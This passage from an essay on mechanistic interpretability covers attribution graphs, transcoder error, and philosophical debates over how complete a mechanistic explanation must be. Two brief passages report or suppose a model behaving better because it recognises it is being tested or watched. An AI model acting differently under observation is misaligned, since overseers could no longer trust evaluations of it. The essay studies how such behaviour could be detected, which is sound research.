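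The graph was still useful for finding the curve. The team had first tried to understand the task without it and made little progress, partly because they had not thought to look for line width and character count separately. Once they knew from the features what to look for, they could study the curve directly. They had no general method for finding such curves when the quantity is harder to define than a number of characters.

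### Whether the features belong to the model

One objection to all of this work is that the features may be products of the transcoder. For example, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature for saying "during", but no feature was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders seemed to split such features more finely, so the parts in the diagram depend on the transcoder size researchers choose.

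In practice, they deal with this by grouping related features by hand, which works but relies on their judgement. They also suggest training transcoders that represent general and specific features together. In the line-breaking study, dictionaries (full sets of features) of different sizes divided the character count into very similar ranges, which is some direct evidence against the objection. But some features still split according to line width. The features therefore look most trustworthy for a quantity that researchers can define independently, and least trustworthy for something like "saying *during*".

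The transcoder may also produce the right outputs through a different mechanism from the model's. On a prompt that pairs capitals with countries, separate transcoders for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another over many layers. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed the features for Copenhagen into the first layer, which made the graph easier to read but hid the reinforcement. If the model does rely on that reinforcement, the simpler graph is less faithful to it.

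To check for such differences, Ameisen and colleagues removed features one at a time on 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect in the model, where 1 is a perfect match. They then made the same changes in the model and in its corrected copy. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Short stretches of a graph are therefore more reliable than long ones, but tracing an answer back to the prompt often requires a long one.

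People can also misinterpret a real feature. Before they plotted the sums, the researchers thought a feature for "6 and 9" represented a sum ending in 5, because of the text that usually followed it. With addition problems, they could check every case and correct the mistake. They doubt that they could label dozens of slightly different features for refusing a request as accurately.

### Whether the remainder matters

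Some of a transcoder's reconstruction error has structure and is not just noise. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the original vector could predict about half of the error in sparse autoencoders. Larger autoencoders mostly struggled with the same pieces of text as smaller ones. These results suggest that adding features won't remove all of the error, though they don't show what it contains.

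In July 2026 Gurnee and others at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which reads a model's activity without a dictionary. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the vector h there would change the final vector, from which the model chooses its words. They average this effect over a thousand prompts and many positions in them, which gives a matrix J:

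J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

If we multiply a vector by J and score the result the way the model scores its own final vector, we get a list of words that the vector generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, the list included "nine" in some middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although the model wrote neither word.

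The patterns that this method picks out account for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the model's activity in any layer. To find out whether they matter more than their size suggests, the team asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. They split the model's representation of each item into two parts: these patterns, which held about 6 or 7 per cent of the variance, and everything else. Swapping one item's patterns for another's moved the new item into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the larger part, scaled to the same strength, did so in 5 per cent.

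A component's share of the variance is therefore a poor guide to what it does. This strengthens the objection about error nodes, because an error of 21.7 per cent could contain something essential to a particular answer, or nothing important. But the comparison somewhat favours the small part, because the researchers selected those patterns for their effect on the model's output and then tested that output. Anthropic also reports that the model can still produce fluent, grammatical text and recall simple facts when it cannot use those patterns.

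The 2026 method partly avoids the problem of error nodes, since it can read a vector whether or not a transcoder reproduces it. It does not turn error nodes into steps in a mechanism, because it shows that "nine" was present but not how the model calculated it. It also does not explain why attention heads attend where they do. Its lists are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers, and the basic version can only identify concepts that correspond to a single token.

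### From one prompt to many

An attribution graph describes one run of the network, and the same task worded differently may use different features. Ameisen and colleagues accept this limit and say the field should aim for circuits that hold for every input. The transcoder's connection strengths do stay the same across prompts, but many of the connections link features that are never active together. In the research model, this was true of a significant proportion of even the strongest connections, which therefore probably have no effect on what the model does.

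Addition is again the exception. When the researchers kept only the features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums, most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features for a number ending in 5 receive input from features for 6 and 9 and from features for 7 and 8. This is good evidence that the graph for 36 + 59 reflects a general procedure, but the test required a task whose possible questions could all be listed.

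Anthropic released a program that lets outside researchers draw their own graphs of small open models such as Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Neuronpedia, a website for sharing interpretability results, published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode. These show that the method works on other models, but they are not a fully independent test because Anthropic took part.

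In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) tested the line-breaking result more independently by looking for the curve in open models from four families, including Llama 3.1 8B and the much smaller Pythia 410M. They report that a model's size alone does not determine how well it predicts line breaks. They also compared the features that track position with their automatically written descriptions, and found cases where the descriptions failed. Such mistakes matter for attribution graphs because a wrong label makes a feature look explained, whereas an error node marks what nobody has explained.

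Outside checks of the 2026 paper are still limited. *J-Space*, an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects responses from invited experts, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the brain theory that inspired the work. Their comments can help readers assess the comparison with the brain, but to test the measurements, other groups would need to repeat the swapping experiments on models they can inspect.

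## How complete an explanation has to be

Anthropic's error nodes show how much of a computation an attribution graph leaves out, but not how much that omission weakens the explanation. That depends on how much of a mechanism an explanation has to contain, which philosophers of science have argued about since Craver set out his norms for explanation in the 2000s. Interpretability researchers similarly disagree about whether to aim for complete explanations.

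### Whether every detail helps

Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, quote Craver's 2007 norm that a good explanation covers "all and only" the parts, activities, properties and features of organisation that bear on the phenomenon. An explanation can therefore fall short by leaving out something relevant or including something irrelevant. In 2011 Craver and David Kaplan added a rule for models. As Hochstein summarises it in *Mechanistic Mayhem*, a model explains more, other things being equal, the more of its variables correspond to structures and causes in the mechanism.

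Mazviita Chirimuuta took this to mean "the more detail the better" and objected that some models in neuroscience explain because they leave the mechanism out. Her examples are canonical neural computations, operations that many different circuits perform. One of them is normalisation, in which a cell's response is its own input divided by the total input to its neighbourhood plus a constant:

response = D / (s + total)

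With s = 1, an input of 3 out of a total of 12 gives 3/13 ≈ 0.23. Doubling the contrast of the whole scene gives 6/25 = 0.24, so the response hardly changes. The cell signals its share of the activity rather than the overall brightness of the pattern. Neuroscientists have found this computation in the fruit fly's sense of smell and in the visual cortex of mammals, though the two systems use different cells and synapses. Chirimuuta explains such a computation by its efficiency, since it reduces the information that neighbouring cells repeat. The synapses of one species add nothing to that explanation, because the other species has different ones.

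Craver and Kaplan replied in 2020 that they had only ever meant relevant details. They treat what is to be explained as a contrast, why one thing happened instead of another, and the contrast determines which details are relevant. If the question is why a squid axon fired instead of staying silent, the strength of the shock matters, but a modest change in the sodium concentration outside the axon may not. That concentration matters a great deal if the question is why the voltage peaked at +40 mV instead of +25 mV, because halving it lowers the voltage at which sodium stops flowing in by about 17 mV (25 × ln 2).

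They also distinguish a single model from everything a field knows. A textbook diagram can leave out the channel's amino acids while the field's explanation still includes them, and the diagram may be better for teaching or calculation. They do not think these advantages make the model explain more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* reports that Craver denies ever holding the stronger view. It adds that his answer raises further questions about what makes an explanation "ideal" if there are legitimate reasons for never giving it.

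The reply refutes the charge that Craver must count every true fact about a neuron as improving an explanation, but it is less convincing about normalisation. Craver and Kaplan class models like Chirimuuta's as abstract mechanistic explanations with limited power, yet a complete description of how one circuit normalises would hardly explain why so many circuits do. Hochstein adds that even if an explanation needs only the relevant details, the models neuroscientists accept as explanatory may lack some of them.

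### Leaving detail out to show organisation

Leaving out some details makes a mechanism easier to explain because it shows how the parts are connected. Levy and Bechtel (2013) argue in *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms* that researchers can explain what a pattern of connections does by setting aside the particular parts and using tools such as graph theory. They draw on research into network motifs, which are small patterns of connections that recur in living cells.

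A common motif is the feedforward loop. Protein X switches on gene Y, and X and the protein from Y together switch on gene Z. When X appears, Y's protein builds up towards its maximum as 1 − e⁻ᵃᵗ, and Z stays off until Y's protein reaches a threshold. If the threshold is a fraction k of the maximum, the delay is

T = (1/a) × ln(1/(1 − k))

For a protein with a half-life of 30 minutes and a threshold at half the maximum, the delay is 30 minutes. A ten-minute signal is therefore too short to switch Z on, but when X disappears, Z switches off at once because it needs both X and Y. The loop filters out brief signals and responds promptly when a long one ends. This holds whatever molecules X, Y and Z are, so naming them would not improve the explanation of the filtering.

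Specifying how Z combines its inputs would improve the explanation. If either protein alone can switch on Z, the same wiring gives no delay at the start of a signal and a delay at its end. An abstraction that kept only the arrows would fit both this loop and one in which Z needs both proteins, so it could not explain the timing of either. Whether a detail is safe to omit depends on the mechanism, so researchers have to test it by changing the detail and checking whether the behaviour changes.

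Boone and Piccinini (2016), in *Mechanistic Abstraction*, go further than Craver and Kaplan. They argue that even an ideally complete explanation involves abstraction, because the phenomenon is usually general. If the phenomenon is how neurons in many animals release transmitter, a property that only squid have is not part of what produces it. On this view, an explanation sometimes has to be abstract to be accurate, not just to be easier to follow.

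### Chosen gaps and unknown ones

Chirimuuta, Levy and Bechtel, and Boone and Piccinini defend leaving out details that make no difference to what is being explained, but their arguments don't justify a gap that nobody can fill. Someone who doesn't know what an MLP layer does to a name can't use this defence, because they don't know whether the missing step makes a difference. This is partly why Hodgkin and Huxley's equations are hard to classify. Levy considers the omission of molecular details a useful abstraction, but Hodgkin and Huxley also didn't know those details in 1952.

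Craver's complaint about filler terms applies only to omissions made from ignorance, since a word like "encode" is harmless when its user could replace it with a description of the mechanism. His completeness norm also covers details left out by choice, but only an omission made from ignorance means that the field itself lacks part of the explanation.

In *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations* (2015), Tudor Baetu proposes using simulation to check an explanation for unknown gaps. Researchers recompose the mechanism as a mathematical model, using the parts, activities and quantities they have measured, and check whether these are sufficient to produce the phenomenon. If the model doesn't produce it, something is missing or wrong, even if nobody had suspected it.

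The test is only as strong as the measurements. Goldbeter's model of the fly clock, for example, could have given the right period even with a part missing, because he chose many of its rates to produce that period. Even a recomposition from the actual parts, like the Kai proteins in a test tube, shows only that those parts are sufficient, not that they are all the living cell uses. A successful recomposition can therefore show that one way of producing the phenomenon has no gap, but still miss a second way.

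Marco Nathan gives black boxes a more positive role in his 2021 book *Black Boxes*. He describes black-boxing as a three-step method in which researchers frame the phenomenon, identify what makes a difference to it, and represent those factors in a model that leaves out how they work. Darwin, for example, could argue for natural selection without knowing how inheritance works. He needed to know only that offspring resemble their parents and that individuals differ.

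That case shows why the method works and how it can go wrong. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin objected that if offspring blend their parents' traits, a rare advantage will be diluted away. If each child is the average of two unrelated parents, the variance of the trait halves every generation, and after ten generations less than a thousandth of it remains. Natural selection would soon have almost nothing to select. Darwin's argument therefore depended on something inside the black box, that inheritance preserves variation, and nobody could show this until biologists understood genes. A black box is safe when the explanation uses only established facts about its inputs and outputs, and Darwin had established only some of the facts he needed.

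### Good parts and bad parts

In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall argues that the mechanists' norms fail to pick out good explanations even when every statement in a model is true. Her example is a neuron that releases transmitter when it receives transmitter. The textbook explanation starts with receptors, continues through sodium channels, and ends with calcium entering at the far end of the neuron. She compares this explanation with three bad models.

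One model includes a side effect. Suppose the membrane around a receptor always vibrates slightly when transmitter binds, but the vibration affects nothing later. A model that ran from transmitter to vibration to calcium to release would have a reliable correlation at every step. Another model divides the neuron's length into four equal chunks, with a change in each chunk causing a change in the next. This is true, and the relations are causal, but it explains very little. The last model describes the whole process in terms of atoms.

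Mechanists can exclude the vibration with a theory of causation, though Franklin-Hall points out that most such theories are not the mechanists' own. The quarter-neurons are harder to exclude. Craver's four tests for a real part, which Weiskopf applied to attentional gates, do not rule them out. Instruments can detect a quarter-neuron's properties, experimenters can manipulate one, and healthy neurons contain four. Requiring stable properties does not exclude them, because every chunk of a neuron has some. If mechanists instead required the most stable parts, they would have to describe neurons in terms of basic physics, since proteins lose their shape outside a narrow range of acidity.

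Craver's test of mutual manipulability also fails to rule out bad parts. It requires that changing the part can change the behaviour of the whole, and that activating the whole can change what the part does. A quarter of a neuron meets both conditions. Mechanists could say that good parts are the ones scientists recognise, but Franklin-Hall replies that this only describes what scientists do, like defining a species as whatever taxonomists call a species.

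The models can be compared by what they let people predict. The quarter-neuron model implies that cutting the cell in the middle stops the release. It doesn't imply that pufferfish poison or removing the calcium from the surrounding fluid will stop it, and the textbook model does. This criterion separates those two models well, but it favors the atomic model most, since in principle that model covers every intervention. Franklin-Hall raises this problem herself. If describing the parts inside a neuron explains more than leaving them out, mechanists need a reason to stop at those parts and not describe what they are made of.

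James Woodward has suggested such a reason. A lower-level detail is irrelevant if, once the higher-level facts are fixed, changing it makes no further difference to the outcome. Given that a channel is open and passing a certain number of ions, the exact positions of its atoms do not affect whether the axon fires. Together, the two answers deal with much of Franklin-Hall's case, but both require someone to specify which interventions and outcomes count, and the mechanists' norms do not specify these.

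Examples like hers are easy to find in neural networks. A model of GPT-2 small that divides its twelve layers into four blocks of three, each changing the input to the next, is true and causal but nearly useless. When researchers choose a transcoder's size, they decide how finely to divide a network, and they have no accepted rule for this either.

### Partial understanding judged by use

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They now start from a problem they want to solve, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest method first. They count understanding as progress when it helps with the task.

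Their best argument comes from the field's record. Interpretability researchers had spent years improving sparse autoencoders on measures such as how accurately they reconstruct a network's activity. When Nanda's group tested the autoencoders on detecting harmful requests in early 2025, they did worse than a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activity. Without a task outside interpretability, the group could have gone on improving scores on its own measures for a long time without noticing this weakness.

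An explanation can also be useful with little detail about the mechanism. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic wanted to know whether the model behaved well in tests partly because it recognised them as tests. Researchers found patterns of activity associated with that recognition and suppressed them, and the model's behaviour became somewhat worse. They had no circuit for how the model recognises a test, but they still learned something they could not have learned by only observing its behaviour.

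Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives a little information and may support a mistaken understanding of the program. A real debugger shows everything at once, including assumptions the programmer did not realize they had made. Gao also argues that future models will differ from present ones, so researchers need to know why a method works if they want warning before it fails.

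Gao's standard for success is a small circuit that is sufficient and necessary, meaning that the circuit does the task when everything else is ablated and the network fails when only the circuit is ablated. Gao and colleagues had just shown such circuits in transformers trained with nearly all connection strengths fixed at zero. One network has to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Two MLP units detect the opening quotation mark and whether it is single or double, and one attention head carries the type to the end of the string. A reader can follow every step, and unlike GPT-2's name circuit, this circuit has no unexplained MLP layers.

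This answers the complaint that ambitious interpretability has no way of measuring progress. But tests of necessity and sufficiency can mislead. If two circuits are redundant, neither is necessary, and whether a circuit appears sufficient can depend on the kind of ablation, as it did for GPT-2's name circuit. The sparse networks are also small and need far more computing power than ordinary networks of similar ability. They show that complete circuits exist in networks trained to have them, but not that researchers can find such circuits in a commercial model.

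Nanda's side can add that Gao's argument about future models also applies to circuits, since a new model may have different ones. Gao's best response is that an explanation gives people something to check. A probe that worked last year may not work this year, and its users may lack the labelled examples to find out. Someone who knows how the old circuit worked can look for what changed.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject the aim that Nanda's group abandoned and Gao defends. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that large networks are complex systems, like weather or societies, whose behaviour people understand better by studying it at a higher level than by tracing the parts. Much of their case is a history of methods that fell short of expectations, from those that highlight important parts of an image to sparse autoencoders.

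Hendrycks and Hiscott also make an argument about size that does not depend on past failures. A model can occupy a terabyte, which is over 300 million pages at three kilobytes a page. People can only grasp a short explanation, which must leave out almost all of that, and what remains may not predict the model's behaviour. They recommend representation engineering, which finds patterns spread over many units that stand for a concept such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them directly.

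Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is right about whole models but weaker about particular abilities. Researchers could largely explain how a model does modular addition because the task follows a rule. Nanda's team gave up on explaining how a model recalls which sports athletes play, a task that follows no rule. The argument therefore depends on most of the behaviour people care about being more like recalling athletes' sports than like doing addition, which nobody has measured.

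Their comparison with weather is also less favourable than it looks, because representation engineering has no equivalent yet of the physical laws for pressure, heat and moisture that let meteorologists forecast without following single molecules. Researchers can show that strengthening a pattern makes a model more honest on the prompts tested, but without a mechanism or a law they have little reason to expect the same effect on very different prompts.

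### Standards for judging a partial explanation

If most explanations of networks will stay partial, researchers need a way to rank them. Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi draw a list of explanatory virtues from four traditions in the philosophy of science. The list includes accuracy, simplicity, how many separate facts an explanation unifies, and how hard it is to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if changing a detail would spoil its fit with the evidence. Their *Evaluating Explanations* favours compact proofs.

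The weaker form of "hash and lookup" does badly on this last virtue because its account of the early layers can be adjusted to fit almost any result. Virtues can also conflict. The curve that Claude uses to count characters is simpler than ten separate features, but the features are easier to find and to trace through a graph. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not say how to weigh virtues against each other, and they list a clear definition of simplicity among the open problems.

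In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), Iwan Williams and colleagues question whether researchers should expect a single ranking. They apply philosophers' work on levels and decomposition to networks, and argue that descriptions at different levels can complement each other. A description of units and a description of an algorithm can both be real explanations, and so can the clock and pizza descriptions if both carry out the same abstract procedure. This is useful advice against looking for the one correct set of parts. But compatible descriptions still have to predict the same results from interventions, and the clock and pizza descriptions differ on what enters the MLP layer.

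Shruti Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, offer a standard for claims instead of whole explanations. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three grades of causal question:

| Grade | Typical experiment | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Train a probe on a model's activity | The activity carries information about X |
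| Intervention | Ablate or patch a component over many prompts | Changing the component changes the output by so much on average |
| Counterfactual | Usually none available | On this prompt, the output would have been different if X had been |

Many claims in interpretability imply a more complete explanation than their evidence supports. A probe that reads "Paris" from a vector does not show that the network uses that information. Similarly, if an ablation lowers the right answer's average score, its effect on any one prompt is still unknown. A component could raise the score by 3 on half the prompts and lower it by 2 on the other half, giving an average effect of 0.5 that does not match its effect on any prompt.

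Anyone can rerun a prompt with one number in the network changed, but it is hard to establish what that change means. To claim that a model would have refused if it had believed the user was a child, researchers must know that their edit altered that belief and nothing else, and they rarely have an independent way to check. The counterfactual standard shows how far a partial explanation can be trusted, which the faithfulness score for GPT-2's name circuit did not, but it doesn't specify how much of a mechanism an explanation must include.

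### Whether the purpose settles it

Philosophers disagree about what an explanation is, and this affects how complete one has to be. On what Hochstein calls the ontic view, the explanation of rising seas is the warming itself, not anyone's description of it, so a purpose can affect how much of the explanation people describe but not how much there is. On the epistemic view, which Bechtel holds, an explanation is an answer that someone gives to a question, so what the questioner wants to know determines when it is complete.

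The two views come closer once Craver and Kaplan make relevance depend on a contrast, because someone has to choose the contrast. A doctor who wants to know why a drug stops pain and a chemist who wants to make a better one need different amounts of detail about the same mechanism. But the choice does not settle which details make a difference. Darwin could choose to explain adaptation without explaining inheritance, but that choice could not make blending inheritance harmless to his explanation.

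Nanda and Gao disagree partly about what an explanation is for. A company that wants to detect harmful requests can label a few thousand of them, measure how often a probe is wrong, and stop if the error rate is acceptable. Someone who wants to know whether a model behaves well only when its input suggests that people are watching can't list in advance the conditions that might change its behavior, or label examples of them. For that purpose, a part that the explanation leaves out through ignorance might be the one that matters, and success on today's tasks is weak evidence that it isn't.

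So an explanation's purpose determines what it has to account for, but which omissions are safe depends only on the mechanism. This favours Nanda's view where researchers can test a partial explanation under the conditions in which they will use it, and Gao's view where they cannot. It does not show that the complete explanations Gao wants are achievable for large models. If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right about size, people may also have purposes that no explanation they can understand will serve.
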